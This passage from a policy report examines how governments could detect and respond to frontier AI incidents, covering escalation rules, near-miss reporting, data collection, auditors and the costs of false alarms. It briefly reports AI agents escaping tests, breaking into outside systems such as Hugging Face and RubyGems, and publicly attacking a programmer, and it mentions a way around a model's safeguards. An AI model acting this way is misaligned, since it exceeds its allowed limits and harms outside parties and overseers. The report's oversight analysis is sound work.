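If the answer to the third question is yes, the incident is escalated at once, even if no harm has followed. If the answer to the fourth is yes, officials should assess the incidents together. Otherwise, an incident is generally escalated only if it involves severe harm (at least level 4 on a five-level scale) and requires international cooperation.

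| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage by a state-sponsored group using Claude; sexualized deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; the seeding of chatbots' training data with Russian propaganda |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
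| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

An alert means countries should share information or offer support. A discarded incident may still be serious, but it needs no international response under these rules. In the ricin case, nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and in the school shooting, AI was a possible way to detect the danger rather than its cause.

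Gomez and colleagues conclude that their rules work reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role is clear. Their evidence is weak because they wrote the rules, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves. Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the rules would fail, and they had no independent list of right answers to check their results against.

Two of the five escalations also look doubtful. The deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the severity test once the researchers grouped individual cases together, but the paper acknowledges that neither met the scale's description of level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the rules have no way to combine those scores. Applied strictly, the rules seem to escalate only three of the ten incidents. A useful next test would be to have officials who had no part in writing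 the rules apply them and see whether they reach the same results.

The researchers' explanation of why incidents go unreported is more convincing than the score, because readers can check much of it against the laws.

### Four reasons that rules miss incidents

Reporting rules can miss important incidents, in part because laws often require confirmed harm. A developer may be able to see that someone has stolen its model or used it to get help with a weapon, but the harm will happen elsewhere. The victims or the police may see the harm without knowing that a model was involved. If both wait for proof that connects the two, nobody reports. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organization can see both the danger and its result. International health rules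 take this approach with smallpox.

Laws can also miss important incidents because they assess them one at a time. At the peak of the Grok case, users were generating about 6,700 sexualized images of people without their consent every hour. An official who looked at each image separately might never find one that met the threshold for a severe incident. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident and has no provision for adding up many smaller ones with the same cause.

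Some thresholds are also hard to apply. A company can't easily program its monitoring software to detect an infringement of EU fundamental rights law, because it would first have to work out which obligations apply and what would violate each one. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer but leave out a great deal. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both.

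Finally, the laws cover events with a beginning and an end, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania. There is no start date and no single incident to report. An alarm based on the total number of people affected would either sound constantly or be set too high to sound at all, leaving the problem unreported.

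### Looking for abnormal changes

Gomez and colleagues recommend monitoring these continuing harms for abnormal changes in how common, severe or widespread they are. Banks already do this with fraud, expecting some losses every month and escalating the matter when losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

Suppose an AI company usually finds signs of psychosis or mania in 65 to 75 of every 100,000 weekly users. A regulator could set the tolerance at 80. The company would then have to report a rise to 90 after releasing a new model, but not a figure within the usual range.

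This also partly solves the problem of establishing cause. Many of the people in OpenAI's estimate would presumably have been ill even without ChatGPT, so the total is weak evidence of how much harm the chatbot does. A sudden rise after a new release would be better evidence, though it could also come from a change in who uses the product or in how the company detects the signs.

Regulators would need to agree on categories of harm, then have companies measure them continuously, and then set tolerances. Agreeing on categories is difficult. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for what it calls disempowerment, such as a chatbot distorting a user's view of reality. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic's measure overlaps with OpenAI's but is not the same, so a regulator can't compare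 the two companies or add up their figures. Both companies' figures also come from one-off studies rather than regular measurements.

A tolerance also misses any harm that was already common when monitoring started, because that harm is part of the baseline. Regulators would still need to judge whether the usual level was acceptable.

### Graduated thresholds in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers technology failures in banks and other financial firms, uses several moderate thresholds instead of one very high one. They include:

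- more than 10 percent of a service's users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a disruption of more than 24 hours
- effects in at least two EU countries
- a financial impact of more than €100,000

An incident generally counts as major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds. Firms must combine incidents with the same root cause, so ten small failures of the same payment software can add up to one reportable incident.

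DORA's financial threshold is thousands of times lower than California's $1 billion, though DORA covers frequent, ordinary failures and California's law covers catastrophes. DORA's design would still suit AI incidents. An agent's intrusion could become reportable if it affected an outside organization and crossed a national border, without anyone having to prove an injury.

DORA's figures would still need adjusting. The breach affecting 10,000 users would exceed the user threshold only if the service had fewer than 100,000 users. The number of users affected is also a poor measure of how dangerous an agent's behavior was. An agent that escaped from a test and was caught within minutes might affect no users but still reveal a serious failure of control.

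DORA also requires financial firms to report major incidents in stages, with a short notice within a day of learning about the incident, a fuller report within about three days after that, and a final one about a month later. Under a rule like this, OpenAI could not have waited to finish its investigation before telling Australia. California's law permits amended reports, so a company there can also report early and add details later.

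### Should companies report near misses?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that governments should require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. The public had learned about that year's cases only because researchers, government testers, breached companies or the developers themselves chose to disclose them. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to identify which agent did what, record-keeping rules, and checks that companies fix what went wrong. It suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

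California's law already applies to internal use. Its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. Most internal incidents still don't have to be reported because they fall below the law's high threshold for harm.

Near misses give officials warning before any harm occurs. They are also likely to be more common than serious accidents, so officials can see patterns sooner. Aviation authorities investigate near misses under a no-blame principle. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses.

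The main argument for requiring such reports is that developers usually have the earliest evidence and the least reason to share it. The delays of 2026 support this. Voluntary disclosure was useful in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. But in the Gemini case, disclosure depended on a newspaper asking the right question, which a warning system can't rely on.

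Opponents worry about the burden on companies. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, she objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Vague duties are expensive because lawyers have to examine every doubtful case, and different rules in several states add to the work. The reporting section of California's law, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, offers a partial solution by allowing the state to accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal standards instead.

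The number of unimportant reports seems a stronger objection. Suppose a company's agents attempt a million tasks a day, and in one of every 10,000 a safeguard stops an agent that tries to exceed its limits. That would produce 100 possible near misses a day. If an official spent half an hour on each, reviewing one company's reports would take about six people working full time, and they might overlook the one important report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the sorting of incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

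Companies could instead report serious near misses individually and send monthly totals for the rest, together with the number of tasks their agents attempted. Officials could then calculate the rate of near misses and see whether agents were testing their limits more often. This would require the common severity scale that the federal agencies have not yet produced.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reports from voluntary briefings in which a developer tells an agency about a new capability or early test results. Companies may speak more freely in such briefings, but outsiders can't tell how well they work. The forum's members had already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how they used the agreement were unclear.

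Candid reports can also expose sensitive information. A full account of a breach could help someone repeat it. Hoefer adds that a record of what engineers knew, and when, would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Partly for this reason, California exempts incident reports from public records requests and plans to publish only anonymous totals each year. The first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, and may cover very few incidents.

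An early notice can leave out the most sensitive details. California's form asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A company can answer those questions without explaining how the breach worked, and give the technical evidence later to a smaller group of investigators.

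## How could a government get the data it needs from AI firms?

Incident reports arrive only when something has gone wrong. A warning system also needs figures from ordinary months, so that officials can calculate rates and recognize unusual changes. AI companies hold most of these figures and largely decide for themselves how much to publish.

### Five kinds of routine data

| Data | Use in a warning system | What leading companies tend to publish | What they tend to leave out |
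|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Find dangerous capabilities early | Reports that accompany new models | Scores of models they haven't released |
| Internal deployment | Find out what agents can do inside the company before a release | Occasional figures, such as the share of code AI writes | Agents' permissions, and how often they exceed their limits |
| Usage volumes | Measure exposure | Numbers of weekly users | Conversations and agent tasks for each product |
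| Blocked misuse | Notice new kinds of attack | Selected cases and some totals of closed accounts | The rate of attempts, and how many the filters miss |
| Computing power | Anticipate more capable models | Plans for new data centers | The amount used to train each model |

AI companies already have much of this information. They count usage to bill customers, and they track computing power to allocate their chips. The cost of collecting the data therefore probably deters them from sharing it less than the risk of what competitors, courts and regulators might do with it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it declined to disclose the computing power used in training, citing competition and safety.

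### Four ways to collect it

Statistical surveys rely on confidentiality, which lets employers answer labor surveys frankly. Under US law, an official who discloses a company's answers can face up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Some Census Bureau surveys are compulsory, but others, including the one on businesses' use of AI, are voluntary. Many companies don't answer voluntary surveys because they have little to gain, even though the risk is low.

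Confidentiality is harder to maintain when there are only a few companies. Suppose three AI developers ran 50 million, 45 million and 5 million agent tasks last month, and an agency published the total of 100 million. The second company could subtract its own 45 million and conclude that the largest had run at most 55 million, which is within 10 percent of the truth. To prevent this, statisticians can withhold a total T if

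T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the two largest companies' figures and p is the margin of error the agency wants to preserve. If p is 15, the left side is 5 million and the right side is 7.5 million, so the agency would withhold the total. It also couldn't tell a regulator which company's near misses had tripled. Surveys are therefore better for measuring AI use across thousands of businesses than for monitoring a handful of developers.

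Bank supervisors in the US can demand data from each bank, which must file a detailed financial return every quarter and let examiners inspect its records and question its staff. A bank that files late or false returns risks fines, and its supervisor can restrict its business. But supervisors don't always act on what they learn. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. Compulsory returns from AI developers would give officials the most complete data, but in the United States they would probably require a new federal law.

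US state laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases, and federal privacy rules let them do so without the patient's consent. They have less reason to hide bad news, since a positive measles test, for example, doesn't reflect badly on the laboratory that found it. But laboratories can miss diseases they don't test for, as the Ebola outbreak in the Congo showed. In AI, a similar duty could apply to outside testers, cloud companies and businesses that an AI agent has broken into. The law might have to override contracts that forbid testers from sharing their findings with anyone except the client.

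Aviation also has a voluntary system that protects people who report their own mistakes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Like voluntary reports of drug side effects, these reports can't show how often a mistake happens.

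### Lessons from nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, from November 2025, examines how American industries have combined such methods. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* covers nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The researchers selected industries with robust reporting systems, developed a framework from the literature, and used it to classify selected systems in each industry. The framework has seven dimensions, which also help to compare NASA's system with California's AI law, SB 53:

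| Dimension | NASA's aviation system | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning and accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Aviation workers to NASA | Developers and the public to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety | Mostly safety, with some security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards and near misses | Mostly harm that has already happened |
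| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Confidential, with names removed | Confidential |
| What happens next | NASA shares safety lessons | The state publishes yearly totals, and the attorney general can seek penalties |

The study found that mandatory reporting usually covers serious harm and goes to a regulator. It can produce a lot of data. By one estimate, device manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90 percent of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database. Mandatory reporting may also make companies more careful, which could explain why complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general.

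Companies also take advantage of gaps in the rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. An AI law that exempted "contained" incidents without defining containment could create a similar loophole.

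Voluntary channels are more useful for near misses, which are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, according to one estimate from healthcare. NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar program, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

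AI companies may be more like railroads than airlines, because they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs rely on labor unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. The study concludes that mandatory reporting alone may not be enough for learning, and that it is unclear whether aviation's voluntary model would work for AI.

The researchers looked for industries with robust systems, so their comparison can't show how often new reporting systems fail. They also didn't weigh the benefits against the costs. The railroad program still shows that confidentiality and a trusted host don't guarantee participation.

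### Government testing in the United States and Britain

Governments currently get most of their direct evidence about unreleased models through voluntary testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI, the US government's testing center, access to models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation to test models before release. Both bodies can learn a lot about a model this way, but a developer can decide which version to share and when.

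Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added the NSA's classified assessment of frontier models. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out how it works:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the secret threshold.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
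3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order requires protection for confidential information and intellectual property, and it rules out a mandatory licensing system. The order covers only a small part of the data a warning system needs. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't detect a model that was unusually good at helping with biological weapons. The order also doesn't cover how much people use companies' models or what agents do inside the companies.

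Like the benchmark, the framework is secret. The government finished it by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In October it was still unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). If it does, Britain could lose early access to American models.

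The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, because nobody outside the agency can then catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. These checks would take time, and the government has a model for at most 30 days, but the centers could check the benchmark before any model arrives.

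### Outside auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026 by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, relies on internal controls and outside auditors. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, with minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one aim of these controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Incidents of this kind occurred repeatedly in 2026.

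Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the labs' commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. None of the dated commitments Stan lists involves sending the auditors' findings to the government. If the government does not receive the findings, an audit might make a company safer but would do little for a national warning system.

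Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells AI assessments and could benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair because an auditor whose client chooses and pays it has a reason to avoid upsetting that client. Financial auditors have professional standards and a regulator, yet KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts two weeks before the bank failed. A government could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors to companies, or by requiring them to report serious findings directly to officials.

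### Europe's powers and the research exemption

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from companies about their general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, and restrict or recall those on the EU market. A company that withholds information or gives misleading answers can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales.

In its first formal requests, the AI Office asked companies how they protect their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose voluntary disclosures about the summer's incidents had not satisfied the office (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes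 loom*).

It is less clear whether these powers cover a model that is still in testing. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the tests from which agents escaped. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's opposing view that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that there is no consensus, because the Act is a product law built around putting things on the market.

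The exclusion doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when an agent reached another company's systems. The companies could reply that the phrase means a planned trial outside the laboratory, not an accident. The Commission's reading seems closer to the purpose of the rules, since a company can't manage the risk of losing control of a model if the company waits until release to start. But the companies' reading is plausible enough that a court may have to decide.

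If the companies won, the AI Office could lose access to the earliest evidence of dangerous capabilities. Even its current powers don't guarantee that it hears about incidents. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

### Trade secrets and users' privacy

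Some of the data officials need is commercially valuable. Scores from an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans, and a leak of the model's weights would be far worse. Officials can reduce these risks by testing models on the developer's own servers instead of taking copies. They could also collect figures on computing power immediately but publish them a year later, or only as ranges. Companies would still have to trust officials not to take what they learn to a competitor, so the law would need to punish leaks.

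Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold usage and misuse figures than to withhold the model itself, because a competitor could learn much less from them. The number of agent tasks a company handles each month, for example, would be only somewhat useful to a competitor. Banks still compete even though they disclose detailed figures about their loans every quarter.

Users' privacy deserves more protection because users have no say in what a company sends to the government. People ask chatbots about illnesses, immigration problems and plans to join a protest. If officials could read those conversations, they could investigate ordinary people using a system meant to detect dangerous capabilities.

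A warning system mostly needs counts, so companies could report the number of conversations in each agreed category, leaving out any category with only a few users. An auditor could review a random sample of conversations on the company's premises and report only how often the company's filter miscategorized them. Relying on counts would make it harder to notice a new kind of misuse that doesn't fit the categories. Companies could describe such cases to officials without naming the user, and police could still ask a court for the conversation.

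### Protecting companies that report

Companies may also fear that their reports will become evidence against them. The nine-industry study cites a survey of healthcare providers in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Without such protection, a company may keep fewer records.

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. The main choice is whether to protect the report or the conduct it describes. For airplane crashes, US law protects only the report. People suing an airline can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence, but they can use much of the factual material that investigators collected. A similar rule for AI could keep a company's candid analysis of a breach out of court but still allow the server logs as evidence.

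Protecting the reported conduct as well as the report itself would encourage more reports, but it could let a negligent company escape responsibility by reporting first. Protecting only the report is probably enough for incidents that harm someone. Near misses could have the broader protection, as in aviation, because there are no victims who would lose the chance to sue.

### Can companies trust the government with the data?

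In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, within days of its release. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the decision as a chaotic ban on foreigners using the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government used export control laws after Amazon apparently told it about a way around the model's safeguards. There had been no formal test and no agreed threshold. Because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

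The government may have had good reasons that it couldn't disclose. But a company that sees a reported weakness lead to a sudden ban will think carefully before reporting one itself. The case also shows why officials would need to verify reports from third parties before acting on them. Amazon develops its own models but is also an investor in Anthropic, and a company with less interest in Anthropic's success could use a report to damage a competitor.

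The American arrangements may also not be fully voluntary. Just Security points out that the June order doesn't invoke any law that lets the government require approval of new models. Yet the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary licensing system in practice, citing the action against Fable and reports that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees, although the two think tanks have quite different politics.

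Requiring data by law might be fairer to companies than pressing them for it informally. The law could specify which data every developer above a certain size must provide, which officials may see it and what they may use it for. A company could then challenge a demand in court. Political misuse would still be possible, as the dismissal of the labor statistics commissioner in 2025 showed, but a law would make it easier to recognize.

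### Should one body both learn and punish?

A single agency would be simpler for companies and could compare everything it received. But the nine-industry study found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals require different designs. People report mistakes more freely to a body that can't punish them. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make their own work look bad.

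The EU's AI Office both receives incident reports and enforces the rules, so it can use a company's frank account of an agent's escape in deciding on a fine. In the United States, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute and isn't a regulator, which makes it a better candidate for receiving reports of near misses. But companies would trust it less if other parts of the government could freely obtain its files.

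Two reporting channels seem better than one, as long as companies can't use one to avoid the other. Companies would be legally required to report serious incidents and routine figures to a regulator. Near misses and concerns from individual employees would go to a separate body, which would remove names and share the lessons. The protection this body offers shouldn't cover incidents that a company must report to the regulator, or the company could use it to hide a serious breach. The body would also need permission to warn the regulator of an immediate danger, and companies should know this before they report.

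### Models that companies can't monitor

Even perfect data from American developers would leave out much of the world's AI use, including everything people do with downloaded copies of open-weight models. US officials would also struggle to enforce a reporting requirement against a Chinese developer with no American business. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, but developers can't report information they don't have.

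Cloud companies could provide some of the missing data on computing power. A widely used AI chip, Nvidia's H100, can perform about 10^15 calculations per second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. For a model that takes 10^26 calculations, the threshold in the US state laws, the work required is:

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

This is about 2.9 million days of work for one chip, or a little over three months for 30,000 chips. A cloud company would notice a customer renting that many. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The department had not finished those rules when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

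Cloud records are much less useful for detecting misuse. A criminal who rents eight chips to run a downloaded model looks like thousands of other customers, and the cloud company usually doesn't inspect what its customers run. Cloud records also miss models that some developers train in their own data centers. Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest cloud services, are not among the six companies that signed the White House accord.

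Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, could report how often each model is downloaded and how many modified versions are advertised as having no safeguards. A sudden rise in downloads of a model that had done well on cyberattack tests would be a useful sign that this capability was spreading. But download counts are a poor measure of the number of users. One company's automated software may download the same model a thousand times, and a group of criminals can share a single copy. Users can also switch to a site in another country.

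Victims may have the only evidence of an attack that used a privately run model, but they seldom contact the government first. In a European Commission poll cited by the nine-industry study, 81 percent of consumers who had problems with a product reported them to the retailer or service provider, 26 percent to the manufacturer and only 10 percent to a public authority. Officials could therefore learn more from the security firms and insurers that victims call.

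Twenty-two US federal agencies already had at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents in 2023, so another reporting form might not help much. A better model is the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each to the right agency. A similar center could ask victims of a cyberattack whether they suspect an AI agent was involved and what evidence they have. It should accept "don't know" as an answer, because many victims won't be able to tell.

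## What does a false alarm cost, and when should a signal lead to action?

With good data from companies, testers and victims, officials could see when an indicator crossed its threshold. They would still have to decide how to respond, knowing that most alarms about rare events are false.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a serious AI-assisted attack on hospitals has a 1 percent chance in any quarter. An indicator goes off before 90 percent of such attacks, but also in 5 percent of the quarters without one. In 10,000 quarters there would be 100 attacks, and the indicator would go off before 90 of them. It would also go off in 495 of the 9,900 quarters without an attack. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, would precede an attack.

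This indicator makes far fewer errors than the one in the earlier banking crisis table, yet a smaller share of its alarms are correct because attacks are ten times rarer than banking crises. An alarm still raises the estimated chance of an attack from 1 percent to 15 percent, while a quarter without an alarm lowers it to about 0.1 percent. Whether 15 percent is enough to act on depends on the downsides of the action.

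### When is a response worth its cost?

On average, a response pays for itself if

p × L × s > C

where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss it would cause, s is the share of that loss the response would prevent, and C is the cost of the response, including any harm it does.

Suppose an attack would cost hospitals $2 billion, and the health ministry has two possible responses to the alarm:

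| | Test backups and install overdue fixes | Disconnect most systems from the internet for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | $400 million |
| Share of loss prevented | 20% | 80% |
| Expected benefit after an alarm | $62 million | $246 million |
| Lowest probability that justifies it | 5% | 25% |

After the alarm, the ministry should test the backups but leave the hospitals connected. The last row comes from rearranging the rule to give p > C / (L × s).

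Most indicators can rise a little or a lot, so the ministry needs a separate threshold for each response. It should start the backup tests when a small rise puts the risk at 5 percent, and disconnect anybody only after a much larger rise. With a single threshold, the ministry would either disconnect hospitals too often or test their backups too late.

A second alarm could justify the expensive response. If another indicator had the same error rates as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first's, two alarms would put the risk at about 77 percent. But errors in AI benchmarks are often correlated, so a second benchmark would usually add much less evidence.

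The rule is harder to use for the worst AI disasters, because estimates of p are mostly guesswork and a large enough L seems to justify almost any response to almost any alarm. Drastic responses can also carry large risks. For example, halting one country's AI research might leave a less careful developer in the lead. The rule is still useful for finding out whether a disagreement matters. Two officials who put the risk at 6 percent and 20 percent should both want to test the backups.

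### Weighing missed events against false alarms

Economists who study financial crises make the same trade-off with a loss function, a formula that scores an indicator by how bad its errors are. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, used one to rank indicators in 18 wealthy countries between 1970 and 2007. If m is the share of crises that an indicator misses and f is the share of calm periods in which it goes off, the loss is:

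θm + (1 − θ)f

The weight θ is between 0 and 1, and a policymaker who worries more about missed crises chooses a higher value. A policymaker who ignores the indicator can either never act, which misses every crisis and gives a loss of θ, or always act, which gives a loss of 1 − θ. An indicator is useful only if using it gives a lower loss than both.

The hospital indicator has a miss rate (m) of 0.10 and a false alarm rate (f) of 0.05. With equal weights on the two errors, its loss is 0.075, far below the 0.5 from ignoring it. At a θ of 0.04, which suits someone much more concerned about false alarms than misses, its loss is 0.052, and ignoring it would be better because that loss is only 0.04.

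This version leaves out how rare crises are. Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, adds the base rate by multiplying each kind of error by how often it can occur. For the hospital indicator with equal weights, the loss becomes:

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.025

Never acting would now give a loss of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Acting on the indicator, which had looked excellent, gives a loss five times as large, because there are so many calm quarters in which it can raise a false alarm. Acting on it is better than never acting only if a missed attack is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which is also the number of false alarms for each correct one. That condition is easy to meet if the response is to check backups, but much harder to meet if the response is to stop the release of a model.

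Governments have to choose these weights without a record of AI disasters to learn from, but this may be less of a problem than it seems. *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* compares thresholds tuned to past data with ones that depend only on how a policymaker weighs the two errors. The simpler thresholds were more stable and did as well or better on new data. An AI agency could likewise choose its weights before any disaster, but it would still need a believable estimate of the probability of one.

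### What past mistakes cost

In January 1976, a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. By December, clinics had vaccinated more than 40 million people and the virus had not spread, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, co-written by David Sencer, who led the CDC at the time. But some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, after vaccination, and the government suspended the program.

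*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* estimates about ten excess cases per million vaccinations, which implies at least 400 excess cases in 1976. Between 3 and 10 percent of people with the syndrome die. As Sencer and his colleague point out, the benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed this risk if the virus had spread, but officials could have made the vaccine and waited to see whether it did. They considered stockpiling and rejected it because they feared that flu would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. In effect, they used the same threshold for making the vaccine and for injecting it, although injecting it unnecessarily would do much more harm than making it unnecessarily.

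BioWatch, an American system that tests city air for biological weapons, shows how officials adapt to an alarm that is usually wrong. The Government Accountability Office counted 149 detections between 2003 and 2014, none of which came from an attack. The Department of Homeland Security objected to the term "false alarm" because the samplers had often found real DNA from harmless relatives of the target bacteria. Local officials learned to look for other evidence before acting, so the false detections caused little disruption. But the same habit could delay the response to a real attack, and the program has cost more than $1 billion.

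The 2009 flu alarm is still disputed. WHO declared a pandemic that June, using criteria based on how far the virus had spread rather than how severe it was. The declaration activated some governments' contracts to buy vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people. Politicians in the Council of Europe accused WHO of wasting public money. An independent review found no sign that drug companies had improperly influenced WHO. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a later study estimated that the virus had killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people. The alarm correctly signaled that the virus was spreading, but it was a poor guide to how much vaccine governments should buy.

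Failing to act can do far more harm than a false alarm. In October 1985, scientists in Colombia published a map showing that an eruption of the volcano Nevado del Ruiz could bury the town of Armero in mud. Officials hesitated to evacuate, partly because they feared the expense and embarrassment of evacuating for nothing. The volcano erupted on the night of November 13, and the mud took more than two hours to reach Armero. About 23,000 people died, most of them in the town. Many could have walked to higher ground in those two hours, so even a very late warning would have saved enough lives to justify many false alarms.

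In a much milder case involving AI, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its agents' attack on Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### What would false alarms about AI cost?

Delaying a model costs its developer money and keeps it from people who would use it well, including those who repair software. A company can reduce both losses by restricting only the dangerous part. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company planned to release the model widely but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If the rating proved too cautious, most customers would have lost very little.

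Lost credibility is harder to limit. There were many warnings about AI and cybersecurity in 2026:

- In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of advanced AI-powered attacks and put the timeline at "not years" but months (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*).
- In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).
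- In October, flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, led to fears that much of the internet would go dark. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, reports that the flaws proved much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested.

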